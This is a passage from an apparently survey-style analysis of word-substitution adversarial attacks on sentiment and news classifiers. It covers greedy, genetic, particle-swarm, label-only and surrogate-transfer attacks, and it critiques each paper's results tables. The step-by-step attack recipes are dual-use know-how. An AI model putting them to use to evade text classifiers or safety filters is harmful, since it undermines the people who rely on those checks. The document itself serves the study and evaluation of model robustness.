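Even when windows don't overlap, two replacements in the same window can raise the pooled value by more than the sum of their separate effects. Say a filter's highest score is 6.4, another window scores 5, and the attacker can raise two of that window's words by 1 each. Either replacement alone takes the window to 6, which leaves the pooled value unchanged. Both together take it to 7, and the pooled value rises by 0.6. The second replacement adds more after the first than it would alone, which submodularity rules out. Lei and colleagues prove their theorem for filters one word wide and extend it to wider ones by treating each window as a single unit. The extension doesn't cover an attacker who replaces the words inside a window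 separately.

The sign conditions fail for a more basic reason. To make a positive review look negative, an attacker usually has to weaken the filters that respond to praise as well as strengthen the ones that respond to complaints. Weakening a filter has increasing returns because max pooling keeps only its highest score. For example, the filter from Jacovi and colleagues gives "still working perfect" a score of 6.42 and "works - perfect" a score of 5.78. If a review contains both, lowering the second phrase to 4 doesn't change the pooled value while the first is still at 6.42. If the attacker has already lowered the first to 4, the same change takes the pooled value from 5.78 to 4. When a review repeats its praise, an attacker who looks only one step ahead may therefore see no benefit in changing the weaker phrase until the stronger one has been lowered.

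With two classes, the missing softmax doesn't affect which replacements a greedy attack chooses, because a softmax never changes which of two altered reviews scores higher. A softmax does remove diminishing returns when the classifier is confident. If each replacement shifts the difference between the two class scores by 1, starting from 3.5 in favour of the correct class, the probability of the wrong class goes from 3% to 8%, 18%, 38% and 62%. Each replacement raises it by more than the one before until the label changes.

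The LSTM is further from its simplified version than the CNN is. It has many hidden units, with both positive and negative weights, and its gates multiply quantities together, so one replacement can change how much effect another has. Its activation functions are S-shaped, and their slope decreases only for positive inputs. The rectified linear function, which many other networks use, doesn't fit the simplified version either, because its slope increases at zero.

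The 63% guarantee applies to the full greedy method, which reconsiders every word after each replacement, whereas PWWS and TextFooler fix the order at the start. Fixing the order would be harmless if the effects of the replacements added up, as they did in the invented review, but submodularity alone doesn't ensure that. The guarantee is also about how far the score rises, while an attack succeeds only if the label changes, and 63% of the best possible rise may not be enough to change it.

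The theorems make it plausible that greedy attacks do well on real classifiers, but they don't prove it. Experiments mostly support the idea. In Yoo and colleagues' tests on the LSTM with Yelp and WordNet, the full greedy attack succeeded on 80.0% of reviews, while the most successful of the searches that took much more computation reached 84.4%. They suggest that the problem may be approximately submodular for transformers such as BERT, but they don't suggest this for LSTMs.

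Lei and colleagues' own experiments contain some evidence to the contrary. Their attack uses gradients to pick up to five words at a time, so it isn't black-box, and it tests substitutes for those words in combination. Against a CNN trained on Yelp, with changes limited to 20% of the words, it succeeded on 55.9% of reviews, compared with 45.0% for a greedy attack that replaced one word at a time. Some of the difference may be noise, since they left a little dropout on during the attack, which can hide the effect of a single word. But the difference is also what we would expect if some replacements work only in combination.

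## Attacks that search over many combinations of words

PWWS and TextFooler never undo a replacement, so an early choice can make them miss a successful attack. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 90% probability of being positive, and the attacker can replace two of its words. The first word has two possible substitutes, A, which lowers the probability to 70%, and B, which lowers it only to 75%. Replacing the second word as well would bring the probability to 60% after A but to 45% after B. A greedy attack picks A, ends at 60% and fails, although picking B would have changed the prediction to negative.

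Repeated praise causes a different problem. If the classifier stays confident as long as either of two compliments remains, TextFooler rejects the substitutes for both. PWWS would eventually replace both, but it would rank them near the end of its list and change words unnecessarily before reaching them.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, checked whether real classifiers have the diminishing returns that the guarantee for greedy search requires. They attacked BERT on 100 texts from IMDB, a bidirectional LSTM on 100 from SST-2 and a CNN on 100 news articles. Only one of the 300 texts had the property. A single tiny violation is enough for a text to fail the test, so the result is less damaging to greedy attacks than it sounds. In their BERT example, a replacement raised the probability of the wrong class by about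 three millionths on its own and by about five millionths after another replacement.

Population methods try to avoid dead ends by keeping dozens of altered versions of a review at once and combining them. They can keep a version with substitute B even though substitute A looks better, and later combine it with a version that replaces the second word.

### The genetic attack

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. The attack starts with 60 versions of the review, each with one replacement. It makes a replacement in four steps:

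1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours and skipping common articles and prepositions.
2. Find up to eight of its nearest neighbours among counter-fitted word vectors, within a distance of 0.5.
3. Keep the four that a language model rates as most likely in that context.
4. Query the classifier with each of the four and keep the one that gives the wrong class the highest probability.

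A version's fitness is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class. If the fittest version changes the label, the attack stops. Otherwise that version goes into the next generation unchanged, and 59 children fill the other places. The attack draws two parents for each child, with chances proportional to their fitness. At every position in the text, the child takes the word from one parent or the other with equal probability. The attack then mutates the child by making one more replacement with the same four steps. The attack fails if it hasn't succeeded after 20 generations or if it changes more than 20% of the words.

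For the invented review "The story is charming and beautifully filmed", one parent might read "The narrative is charming and attractively filmed" and the other "The story is wizardly and beautifully taped". Neither parent has both "attractively" and "taped", the pair that changed the label in the earlier example, but a child has a one in four chance of getting both.

The attack makes 60 replacements at the start and 59 in each generation. Each replacement takes up to four queries, so a full run can take nearly 5,000.

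Alzantot and colleagues attacked a 128-unit LSTM that was 90% accurate on IMDB. They used 1,000 correctly classified reviews, limited to 100 words each. The attack succeeded on 97% of them and changed 14.7% of the words on average. In one review, it replaced "terrible acting, terrible plot" with "horrific acting, horrific plot" and made three other changes, which moved the prediction from 78.0% negative to 59.8% positive.

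A simpler attack, run for comparison, repeated the four replacement steps on a single version of each review. It succeeded on 52% of the reviews and changed 19% of the words. The 45-point difference in success rate overstates the benefit of using a population of versions, because the simpler attack picked its words at random instead of ranking them and used far fewer queries.

*TextAttack* (2020) lists the same population size, number of generations and 20% limit for its version of the attack, but adds a rule against changing the same word twice. This means a mutation can't replace a poor substitute with a better one.

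### The particle-swarm attack

Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, changed both the source of substitutes and the search method. They took substitutes from HowNet, which describes each sense of a word using basic units of meaning called sememes. One word can replace another if both are the same part of speech and a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other.

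On SST-2, HowNet supplied an average of 11.0 substitutes per word, compared with 3.1 from WordNet and 3.3 from the genetic attack's method. WordNet had none for "pie", while HowNet had 63, including "cheese", "popcorn" and "ham". Zang and colleagues count many of these as appropriate, although "popcorn" is not a near-synonym of "pie".

The search is a form of particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate solutions move towards the best ones found so far. Each of the 60 particles is a version of the review, starting with one random replacement. The score is again the probability of the wrong class. The attack records the best version found by each particle and by the whole swarm, and it stops when any version changes the label or after 20 rounds.

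Each particle also has a velocity for every word, which controls how likely it is to copy that word from one of the best versions. If $x_d$ is the particle's current word at position $d$, $p_d$ the word in its own best version and $g_d$ the word in the swarm's best version, the velocity changes by the rule

$$v_d \leftarrow \omega v_d + (1-\omega)\,[I(p_d, x_d) + I(g_d, x_d)]$$

where $I$ is 1 if the two words are the same and $-1$ if they differ. The weight $\omega$ falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the search. When a particle moves towards a best version, it copies each word with probability $1/(1+e^{-v_d})$. Early on, particles mostly move towards their own best versions, and later they mostly move towards the swarm's.

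The signs in this formula look reversed. If a word has velocity 0 and differs from both best versions, then with $\omega$ at 0.8 its velocity falls to $-0.4$ and its chance of being copied over falls from 50% to 40%. Words that already match get a higher chance, but copying them has no effect. The formula is worth checking before reimplementing the attack from the paper.

After moving, a particle may mutate by getting one random replacement, with probability 1 minus twice the share of words already changed. A particle with 10% of its words changed therefore mutates 80% of the time, and one with half its words changed never does. Zang and colleagues also discard successful attacks that change more than 25% of the words.

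They attacked a max-pooled bidirectional LSTM with 1,000 correctly classified texts per dataset, each between 10 and 100 words long. The full attack succeeded on 100% of the IMDB reviews and 93.8% of the SST-2 sentences. They also tried every pairing of three sources of substitutes with three search methods, where "greedy" is the search from PWWS. These are the success rates on SST-2:

| Substitutes | Greedy | Genetic | Particle swarm |
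|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors and language model | 69.0% | 67.7% | 78.5% |
| WordNet | 73.3% | 73.0% | 79.2% |
| HowNet | 87.7% | 78.5% | 93.8% |

Switching from greedy search to the swarm adds 5.9 points when the substitutes still come from WordNet, while switching from WordNet to HowNet adds 14.4 points when the search is still greedy. Most of the gain over PWWS therefore comes from HowNet's larger set of substitutes.

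The two pairings with entries of 78.5% have published results that are identical to the last digit on all three datasets and both target classifiers, so at least one set is almost certainly a copying error.

### BAE and A2T

Two later attacks went back to ranking words. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) ranks words by the effect of deleting them, as TextFooler does, but gets its substitutes from BERT. The attack hides a word, takes the 50 words BERT predicts are most likely to fill the gap, and drops those that are a different part of speech or make the text too dissimilar to the original. The substitutes usually fit the sentence but may not preserve its meaning. In "the food was good", BERT may well predict "bad" in place of "good".

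On MR, BAE lowered an LSTM's accuracy from 81.2% to 24.2% and a CNN's from 76.7% to 20.8%. A version that could also insert a word next to each replaced one lowered the accuracies to 7.5% and 7.9%, but it is not purely a word-substitution attack.

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed A2T to produce altered texts quickly for use in training. It ranks words by the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to each word vector, which takes one forward and one backward pass. In their test on 1,000 IMDB reviews, giving TextFooler this ranking roughly halved its running time. A2T, which also uses a similarity check that needs less computation, was about three times as fast as the original TextFooler. Computing the gradient requires access to the network's internals, so A2T isn't a black-box attack. Yoo and Qi chose strict constraints and attribute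 A2T's fairly low success rates to them.

### GAversary

Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) returned to genetic algorithms with GAversary, an attack described in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*. It stores each version of a text as a list of positions and replacement words. Each starting version gets five mutations, which change up to five words. When choosing parents, the attack favours versions that bring the classifier closest to changing its label. A child has a 50% chance of receiving each of its parents' replacements. If both parents have replaced the same word, the child takes one of the two substitutes at random.

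A mutation replaces a random word that isn't a stop word. It hides the word and uses up to four words on each side as context to find candidates whose GloVe vectors best fit the gap. It then queries the classifier with the candidates and keeps the most damaging one.

It is unclear how the search finds candidates. BERT can predict a missing word from its context, but GloVe has one fixed vector per word and none for a gap, and Singh and colleagues don't explain how they compute a vector for the gap. Their examples look more like ordinary neighbours of the hidden word than predictions from context, such as "numerals" for "figures" and "mister" for "mr". GAversary and A2T both replaced "powerful" with "emphatic" in the same sentence, and A2T takes its candidates from counter-fitted vectors without using context.

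Singh and colleagues ran the three attacks on TextAttack's ready-trained classifiers. These are the results on MR, where similarity is the Universal Sentence Encoder's score for the altered text against the original:

| Classifier | Attack | After-attack accuracy | Perturbation rate | Similarity | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN (76.83% clean) | BAE | 27.58% | 12.85% | 0.85 | 59 |
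| | A2T | 44.28% | 13.68% | 0.86 | 16 |
| | GAversary | 5.82% | 21.37% | 0.83 | 92 |
| LSTM (77.86% clean) | BAE | 24.95% | 11.75% | 0.86 | 57 |
| | A2T | 38.56% | 11.37% | 0.88 | 14 |
| | GAversary | 7.04% | 20.42% | 0.84 | 89 |

GAversary did by far the most damage, but it changed about four words in a 20-word sentence, while the other attacks changed two or three. The five mutations in each starting version probably explain much of the difference in word changes. Its fitness score also doesn't penalize extra changes.

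BAE and A2T reject substitutes that fail their part-of-speech and similarity checks, but GAversary has no such checks. In one example, it changed "over the screen" to "over per screen", even though "the" is on the list of words it is supposed to leave alone.

Another flaw in the comparison with A2T is that Singh and colleagues present both rivals as suitable black-box comparisons, although they describe A2T's word ranking as gradient-based. A2T's access to the model's gradients partly explains its low query count.

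Query counts also predict running time poorly here. On the CNN, GAversary took 66 seconds and BAE took 666, even though BAE made fewer queries. BAE has to run BERT to find its candidates, which takes much longer than running a small CNN.

The settings are inconsistent too. The paper's text gives a population of 60 and suggests a limit of 20 generations, while its table of settings gives a population of 20 and a limit of 30 generations. Neither population size fits the query counts easily. Even 20 starting versions with five mutations each make 100 mutations, and each mutation is supposed to involve testing several candidates, yet the average attack on the CNN used 92 queries. The program may stop as soon as any candidate succeeds, or it may count queries differently. If the counts are right, a typical attack ends before recombination can help much.

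### Telling a better search from looser rules

An attack can succeed more often because it searches better or because it accepts more altered texts. To separate the two, an evaluator has to change only the search method and fix the search space, which is the set of altered texts that the substitutes and constraints allow. Yoo and colleagues therefore argue that a new search method should be tested in the search space of the attack it is meant to beat. They point out that Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with the genetic attack even though the two used different filters. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* follows this rule and tests its search method in the search space of each attack it is compared with.

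Yoo and colleagues also had to repair the population methods. The original genetic and swarm attacks could combine two acceptable versions into one that broke the constraints, so they added a check after each combination. They included beam search as well, which works like the full greedy attack but keeps the best few versions at each step instead of only one. These are the success rates and average queries per success for their LSTM on MR:

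| Search | Word vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion ranking | 36.2%; 27 | 72.0%; 35 | 80.2%; 50 |
| Full greedy | 38.4%; 29 | 74.2%; 59 | 87.6%; 187 |
| Beam search, 8 versions | 38.6%; 127 | 76.0%; 222 | 88.8%; 427 |
| Genetic | 39.0%; 375 | 76.0%; 730 | 88.6%; 949 |
| Particle swarm | 39.0%; 1,592 | 76.6%; 1,179 | 89.0%; 795 |

Switching the search method changes the success rate by 3 to 9 points within a column, while switching the search space changes it by 44 to 50 points within a row. The swarm search beats the full greedy attack by at most 2.4 points and uses 4 to 55 times as many queries.

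Population methods don't seem to change fewer words either, although Alzantot and colleagues listed this as one of the advantages of these methods. With WordNet substitutes on MR, the full greedy attack changed 10.2% of the words, the genetic attack 12.0% and the swarm attack 13.9%. On the longer Yelp reviews, also with WordNet substitutes, the genetic attack succeeded slightly less often than the full greedy attack (78.5% against 80.0%) and used about seven times as many queries.

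Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on published attacks, keeping each attack's substitutes and constraints but replacing its search with a local search. The local search starts from the original text. At each step, it adds a replacement, undoes one or swaps one substitute for another, choosing whichever change helps most. It stops when the attack succeeds or no single change helps.

| Attack, target and dataset | Original search | Local search |
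|---|---|---|
| Genetic, LSTM, IMDB | 94.6%; 2,257 | 99.3%; 665 |
| Particle swarm, LSTM, SST-2 | 93.7%; 1,269 | 94.1%; 295 |
| PWWS, LSTM, IMDB | 87.8%; 153 | 92.3%; 579 |
| PWWS, CNN, IMDB | 82.8%; 153 | 85.6%; 599 |
| TextFooler, LSTM, MR | 88.5%; 102 | 94.5%; 565 |
| TextFooler, CNN, MR | 90.1%; 101 | 96.0%; 566 |

The local search did better than the population methods while using fewer queries. It also did better than the ranked attacks, though it used more queries than they did. Being able to undo a replacement seems to have helped little. When Liu and colleagues removed this ability, leaving a full greedy search, success against the LSTM on SST-2 fell only from 94.1% to 93.6%. Some attacks fail because of dead ends, but testing all the remaining words again after each replacement avoids most of these failures.

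Giving every search method the same search space is not enough for a useful comparison if the space is too small or too large. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) repeated part of Yoo and colleagues' comparison on MR with BERT as the target. With a minimum word similarity of 0.9, the average word in the set of vectors has only 0.72 possible substitutes, so there is little to search. Full greedy search succeeded on 20.6% of the sentences, the swarm on 22.0%, and repeatedly trying random substitutes and keeping those that helped on 17.3%. Without any constraints, greedy search and the swarm both reached 100%, and the random method reached 98.7%.

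Even without constraints, a good search still reduced the number of words changed, which a success rate alone doesn't show. The random method changed 37.5% of the words, while full greedy search changed 9.2%.

These results make GAversary's search look weak. Against BERT on MR, it lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, so it succeeded on about 77% of the sentences BERT had classified correctly. It changed 20.7% of the words and used 133 queries on average. In Berger and colleagues' unconstrained test, plain deletion ranking succeeded on 99.8%, changed 16.4% of the words and used 148 queries. Both tests used a BERT classifier from TextAttack, but the comparison isn't exact, partly because Berger and colleagues may have let their attacks change stop words. A direct test would run a ranked greedy search with GAversary's own candidates and no filters, then run GAversary with BAE's filters.

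## Attacks with labels only, few queries or a surrogate model

An attacker who sees only labels can't rank words the way PWWS and TextFooler do. In the invented review "The story is charming and beautifully filmed", masking or replacing any single word leaves the label positive, so the attacker would learn nothing about which words to replace.

Label-only attacks first replace enough words to change the label, then restore original words for as long as the label stays wrong. Each query in this second stage shows whether the attack still works without a particular substitute.

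If the attacker starts with "The narrative is wizardly and attractively taped" and the effects of the four substitutes are additive, the probability of the positive class is 25%, but the attacker sees only the label "negative". Restoring "charming" raises the probability to 35%, and restoring "story" as well raises it to 41%. Restoring either of the other two words would raise it above 50%, so the attack stops at "The story is charming and attractively taped", the same text that PWWS found.

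The order of restoration matters. If the attacker restores "beautifully" first, the probability rises to 49% and the label stays negative. The attacker then can't restore any of the other three words, so the attack ends with three changed words instead of two.

### How HQA-Attack restores and refines

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HQA-Attack*, choose the order by similarity to the original text. Their attack works like this:

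1. Replace nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random synonyms until the label changes. Each word has 50 candidates, taken from counter-fitted word vectors.
2. For each changed word, compute how similar the text would be to the original if that word went back. Try the restorations in order, most similar first, and keep the first one that leaves the label wrong. Then compute the similarities again and repeat until no word can go back.
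3. For each word that is still changed, look for a better synonym.
4. Start again from the original text and insert the chosen synonyms one at a time until the label changes. Return to step 2 with the result.

The attacker computes the similarity scores without querying the target classifier, but restoring words in step 2 can take up to $n(n+1)/2$ queries for $n$ changed words. A random start that changes 31% of a 215-word review leaves about 67 words to restore, which could take up to 2,278 queries.

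Step 3 saves queries by testing only a few of the 50 synonyms. It tries five at random and keeps the one that gives the most similar text while the label stays wrong. Call this word's vector $\bar v$ and the text's similarity to the original $\bar s$. The attack then takes five synonyms of that word, with vectors $v_j$, and computes the similarity $s_j$ that each would give. It combines them into a direction in which similarity should rise:

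$$u = \sum_{j=1}^{5} \alpha_j (v_j - \bar v), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{s_j - \bar s}{\sum_l |s_l - \bar s|}$$

The direction shifts towards synonyms that improve similarity and away from those that reduce it. The attack then picks the synonym of the original word that lies closest to this direction from $\bar v$ and keeps the label wrong.

Liu and colleagues measured how much the later steps contribute by attacking a CNN under a limit of 1,000 queries. Each cell gives the perturbation rate, then the similarity to the original on a scale from 0 to 1.

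| Dataset | Random start only | Restoring words, then random synonyms | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 39.2%; 0.18 | 11.7%; 0.74 | 11.2%; 0.75 |
| Yelp | 38.6%; 0.18 | 7.9%; 0.85 | 6.3%; 0.88 |
| IMDB | 31.0%; 0.35 | 3.9%; 0.92 | 3.3%; 0.93 |

Restoring original words accounts for most of the reduction in perturbation rate on MR and IMDB, and searching for better synonyms adds little. Without the restoring step, the perturbation rate is 12.6% on MR but 17.2% on IMDB, so restoration matters much more on long reviews.

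Against its CNN, TextFooler changed 14.3% of words on MR, 8.3% on Yelp and 3.5% on IMDB. The full attack changed fewer, even though it didn't have TextFooler's access to the probabilities. TextFooler never undoes a replacement, but it used far fewer queries on MR. Hiding the probabilities therefore increases the number of queries an attack needs, but it gives little protection against an attacker who can make 1,000.

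### Why label-only success rates look so high

HQA-Attack and the three other label-only attacks in the same test all reduced the accuracy of both the CNN and the LSTM to 0.7% on MR. The results are identical because all four attacks start the same way, by replacing a large share of the words with random synonyms. If this changes the label, the attack has already succeeded, and the later steps only improve the text. The after-attack accuracy therefore measures how often a classifier still predicts the right label after the random replacement, which is almost never. The attacks differ only in how many words they change and how similar the final text is to the original.

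One of the four is LeapAttack, from 2022. It moves the altered text close to the point where the label changes, tries random variations there, and uses the resulting labels to estimate which direction in the space of word vectors would help. It then picks real words that lie in that direction. On MR it changed 14.0% of the words for the CNN, compared with HQA-Attack's 11.2%. (For two of the other attacks, the published IMDB results for the CNN and the LSTM are identical to the third decimal place, which is almost certainly a copying error.)

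*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed for much smaller query budgets. It also starts from a random change to the text and restores some words. It then repeatedly proposes a random synonym at one of the changed positions, which it can revisit. Before using a query, it scores the proposal on similarity, number of changed words, grammar, fluency, and how often changes at that position have appeared in successful versions. The better the score, the more likely the attack is to submit the text. The method is based on Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a standard way to draw samples from a distribution that is hard to sample directly.

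These are their results for an LSTM on MR:

| | 50 queries | 100 queries | 150 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, all label-only attacks | 94.4% | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| Success rate, TextFooler | 27.0% | 79.0% | 95.6% |
| Words changed, HQA-Attack | 20.5% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| Words changed, LBA | 12.0% | 10.8% | 10.3% |
| Words changed, TextFooler | 11.9% | 11.8% | 12.8% |

With a limit of 50 queries, the attacks that get less information from the classifier seem to do far better than TextFooler, but TextFooler uses about 20 of those queries to rank the words, while a random start can succeed within a few draws. When HQA-Attack succeeds within that limit, it changes about four words in a 20-word sentence. LBA changes about as many words as TextFooler, and its advantage over HQA-Attack shrinks as the limit rises.

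Even LBA's versions often seem to change the meaning. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label 50 MR sentences that LBA had altered to fool BERT with 100 queries, and the volunteers gave the correct original label only 70.4% of the time. There is no matching result for the unaltered sentences, so some of the errors may have been on sentences that were already hard to label.

### Different attacks succeed on different texts

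A random start is not enough once an evaluator limits the changes. When Chen and colleagues allowed at most 1,000 queries and changes to at most 10% of the words, and required a similarity of at least 0.9, HQA-Attack succeeded on only 36.5% of SST-2 sentences against a CNN.

OASIS runs up to three label-only attacks in sequence, with a shared budget of 1,000 queries. It starts with HQA-Attack. If that fails to change the label or breaks one of the limits, OASIS runs VIWHard from the original text, then TextHacker if VIWHard also fails. VIWHard uses a surrogate model to find important words and a language model to suggest substitutes that fit the context. TextHacker records which edits have changed the label and uses that record to guide its search.

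| Target and dataset | HQA-Attack alone | VIWHard alone | TextHacker alone | All three in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, SST-2 | 36.5% | 32.9% | 22.4% | 52.3% |
| LSTM, SST-2 | 28.4% | 26.1% | 21.4% | 38.7% |
| CNN, Yelp | 81.4% | 18.6% | 65.1% | 85.2% |
| LSTM, Yelp | 81.4% | 23.3% | 73.3% | 89.3% |

Against the CNN on SST-2, the sequence's success rate was 15.8 points higher than that of its best member, HQA-Attack. The second and third attacks therefore succeeded on about a quarter of the sentences that HQA-Attack had missed. The three attacks often succeeded on the same sentences, since with no overlap their combined success rate would have been 91.8%. The gain was only one point against DistilBERT on SST-2, where the sequence reached 44.8% and HQA-Attack alone reached 43.8%.

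Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit to the attacks' different paths through the possible changes, but that is probably only part of the explanation. A 10% limit allows one changed word in a sentence of 10 to 19 words, and the average perturbation rate for the CNN on SST-2 was 6.4%, or about one word in 16, so most of these successes must have needed only one replacement. A 19-word sentence with 50 candidates per word has at most 950 versions with one replacement, and an attacker with 1,000 queries could try them all.

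VIWHard also draws its substitutes from a different source. Some of the sentences it succeeded on after HQA-Attack failed may have needed a word that wasn't among HQA-Attack's candidates. If so, running the two attacks in sequence succeeds partly because it gives a larger search space, just as Zang and colleagues' attack gained more from HowNet's substitutes than from its swarm search.

Chen and colleagues chose the sequence with a genetic algorithm that rewarded a high success rate and a low perturbation rate on 100 MR sentences, with BERT as the target. They then used the same sequence on every other dataset and classifier. Seven attacks can form only 210 ordered sequences of three, although Chen and colleagues say testing every sequence would be impractical. Their algorithm keeps 30 sequences for 10 generations, which allows about 300 tests before it removes duplicates.

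The choice of sequence doesn't seem to matter much for sentiment. HQA-Attack alone succeeded on 37.5% of sentences against a Qwen2.5 language model trained for SST-2. A sequence of the three attacks that did best individually reached 40.1%, and the sequence from the genetic algorithm reached 42.0%. Against the CNN, a pair of attacks that other researchers had combined by hand reached 48.2%, close to OASIS's 52.3%. That pair includes TextFooler, which normally needs probabilities, so it may have had an unfair advantage.

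A success rate from one attack is therefore a lower limit on the share of texts that an attacker could flip under the same rules. An evaluator who ran only TextHacker would have reported that 22.4% of the CNN's correct SST-2 predictions were vulnerable, when at least 52.3% were. It is safer to run several attacks and count a text as broken if any of them succeeds. That total is still a lower limit and would probably rise if each attack had its own 1,000 queries.

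### Using another model's mistakes

An attacker can also train a surrogate model on similar data, attack it with as many queries as they like, and then submit only the altered texts to the target classifier. An altered text transfers if it also fools the target.

Ren and colleagues took the IMDB reviews that PWWS had altered to fool their CNN and tested them on three other networks: a CNN with an extra layer, a CNN that started from GloVe vectors, and a bidirectional LSTM. The altered reviews lowered the accuracy of these networks too, though somewhat less for the LSTM and the CNN with the extra layer.

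PWWS stops as soon as the first network changes its label, so its texts are often changed just enough to fool that network and may not fool another. In a second test, Ren and colleagues made every attack replace 10% of the words, instead of the 3.8% that PWWS had needed. PWWS's texts then transferred much better than those of the other attacks.

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, ran a larger test with 63 models. These included one-way and bidirectional LSTMs, CNNs and relatives of BERT, with different word vectors and numbers of layers. The networks read whole words, single characters or both. For each pair of models, they took 500 altered texts that had fooled one model and counted how many also fooled the other.

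Some models are easier to fool than others, whatever the source of the texts. To allow for this, they trained each model twice with different random starting weights and measured transfer between the two copies. They then measured how far transfer fell below this baseline when they changed one feature of the source model. These are the average falls on MR, in percentage points:

| Feature changed | PWWS | Genetic attack |
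|---|---|---|
| How the model splits up the text | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Network design | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Word vectors | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The order is the same for both attacks. Switching between an LSTM and a CNN matters less than switching between word-based and character-based input. This makes sense because a word-based network has separate vectors for "flaw" and "flaws", while a character-based one receives two nearly identical strings. An attacker who wants to fool a word-based LSTM may therefore do better with a word-based CNN as the surrogate than with a character-based LSTM.

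The drops were much smaller for the genetic attack, so how well texts transfer depends on the attack as well as the two models. It also depends on the direction of transfer. Yuan and colleagues give a full breakdown by architecture only for a set of news articles. In that set, 34.8% of the texts that had fooled BERT and related models also fooled CNNs, but only 16.9% transferred in the other direction. Between bidirectional LSTMs and CNNs, the rates were almost equal in the two directions, at 33.7% and 33.4%.

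### Replacement rules that need no queries

Yuan and colleagues then used six of their models to make a list of general replacement rules. They tried each possible substitution throughout the training data and recorded the average change in the six models' mean output. To alter a new text, the attacker applies the strongest rules for its correct label until 30% of the words have changed, without ever querying the target model.

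One of the rules for positive MR reviews replaces "flaws" with "flaw". In the training data, "flaws" was associated with positive reviews and "flaw" mostly with negative ones. This pattern is presumably an accident of a small dataset, but any model trained on that dataset can learn it. A rule for negative reviews replaces "excellent" with "splendid", because "excellent" occurred in both classes and "splendid" only in positive reviews.

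To see how much of the results such accidents could explain, Yuan and colleagues made a second list based only on how often each word occurred with each label. The table gives the success rates on MR.

| Method | Queries per text | LSTM | CNN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from six models | 0 | 95.3% | 89.1% | 58.3% |
| Rules from word counts | 0 | 87.3% | 84.3% | 45.1% |
| PWWS | about 97 | 95.2% | 93.5% | 78.5% |

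A list based on simple counts fooled both the LSTM and the CNN on more than 84% of the sentences. Much of what transfers between models therefore seems to come from the data they share, and differences in how the networks process text matter less. BERT was harder to fool, probably because it had learned about these words from far more text than the MR dataset contains.

The 30% limit is high, since it allows six changes in a 20-word sentence. The attacker also needs training data similar to the target's, and here it was the same data. Reviews from another website would contain different accidental patterns, so some of the rules based on them might not work against the target.

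### SEP-Attack and its ten attempts

*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses several surrogate models for each text instead of a fixed list of rules. The five models are an LSTM, a CNN, BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa. When one is the target, the other four are the surrogates.

The attack combines the surrogates' outputs using four sets of weights, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. With each set, it ranks the words by the effect of deleting them and replaces them with the most damaging synonyms until the text exceeds the permitted distance from the original. It then undoes the replacements that contribute least until the text is back within the limit. The limit is 0.15, apparently meaning 15% of the words, and the attack first goes up to 0.20. Exceeding the limit lets the attack correct mistakes in the initial ranking.

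Ten rounds with each of the four sets of weights produce 40 altered versions. To score each version, the attack swaps a few more of its words for close synonyms and measures how strongly the surrogates predict the wrong label. A version that still works after these changes should depend less on the surrogates' peculiarities. The attack submits the ten best versions to the target and succeeds if the target mislabels any of them.

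Liu and colleagues used 500 test texts per dataset to compare SEP-Attack with Yuan and colleagues' rules and with a method that runs TextFooler on the combined surrogates.

| Dataset | Method | LSTM | CNN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | TextFooler on surrogates | 26.2% | 22.2% | 19.1% |
| | Replacement rules | 49.5% | 45.6% | 38.0% |
| | SEP-Attack | 78.5% | 75.9% | 70.2% |
| Yelp | TextFooler on surrogates | 30.0% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
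| | Replacement rules | 52.8% | 52.7% | 42.7% |
| | SEP-Attack | 93.6% | 82.9% | 93.0% |
| IMDB | TextFooler on surrogates | 46.5% | 53.0% | 37.4% |
| | Replacement rules | 65.7% | 57.7% | 25.9% |
| | SEP-Attack | 99.5% | 98.8% | 99.1% |

The replacement rules succeeded on 95.3% of MR sentences against the LSTM in Yuan and colleagues' test but only 49.5% here. The tighter limit on changes probably explains much of the difference, since a 15% limit allows three changed words in a 20-word sentence instead of six. The surrogates and targets were also different.

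SEP-Attack's success rates aren't directly comparable with ordinary transfer rates, because it gets ten attempts at each sentence instead of one. If each of the ten versions had an independent 14% chance of fooling the LSTM, at least one would succeed on about 78% of the sentences. The real versions share the same original text and surrogates, so their chances aren't independent, and the success rate for a single version could be much higher than 14%. The ten attempts make this a label-only attack with a very small query budget, because the attacker has to see the labels to know which version worked.

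TextFooler returns only one altered text, so it gets little use out of ten attempts. SEP-Attack uses more of the permitted changes, as in Ren and colleagues' second test, and it submits a varied set of versions. The final selection step contributes very little. Choosing the ten versions without it lowered success against BERT on Yelp only from 93.0% to 92.7%. (The published comparison gives 99.1% for the full attack, but that is the IMDB result, and the other tables have 93.0% for Yelp.)

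Liu and colleagues also compared SEP-Attack with attacks that query the target up to 100 times. TextFooler needs more queries than that just to rank the words of an average IMDB review. The comparison is useful for an attacker with very few queries but gives little indication of how well those attacks could perform with more.

The MR results have a separate problem because some of the test sentences were probably in the training data. The CNN was 94.6% accurate on unaltered MR sentences and BERT 96.7%, compared with 79.9% and 85.8% in Jin and colleagues' tests. A CNN of this kind shouldn't come close to 95% on MR. The accuracies on Yelp and IMDB look normal.

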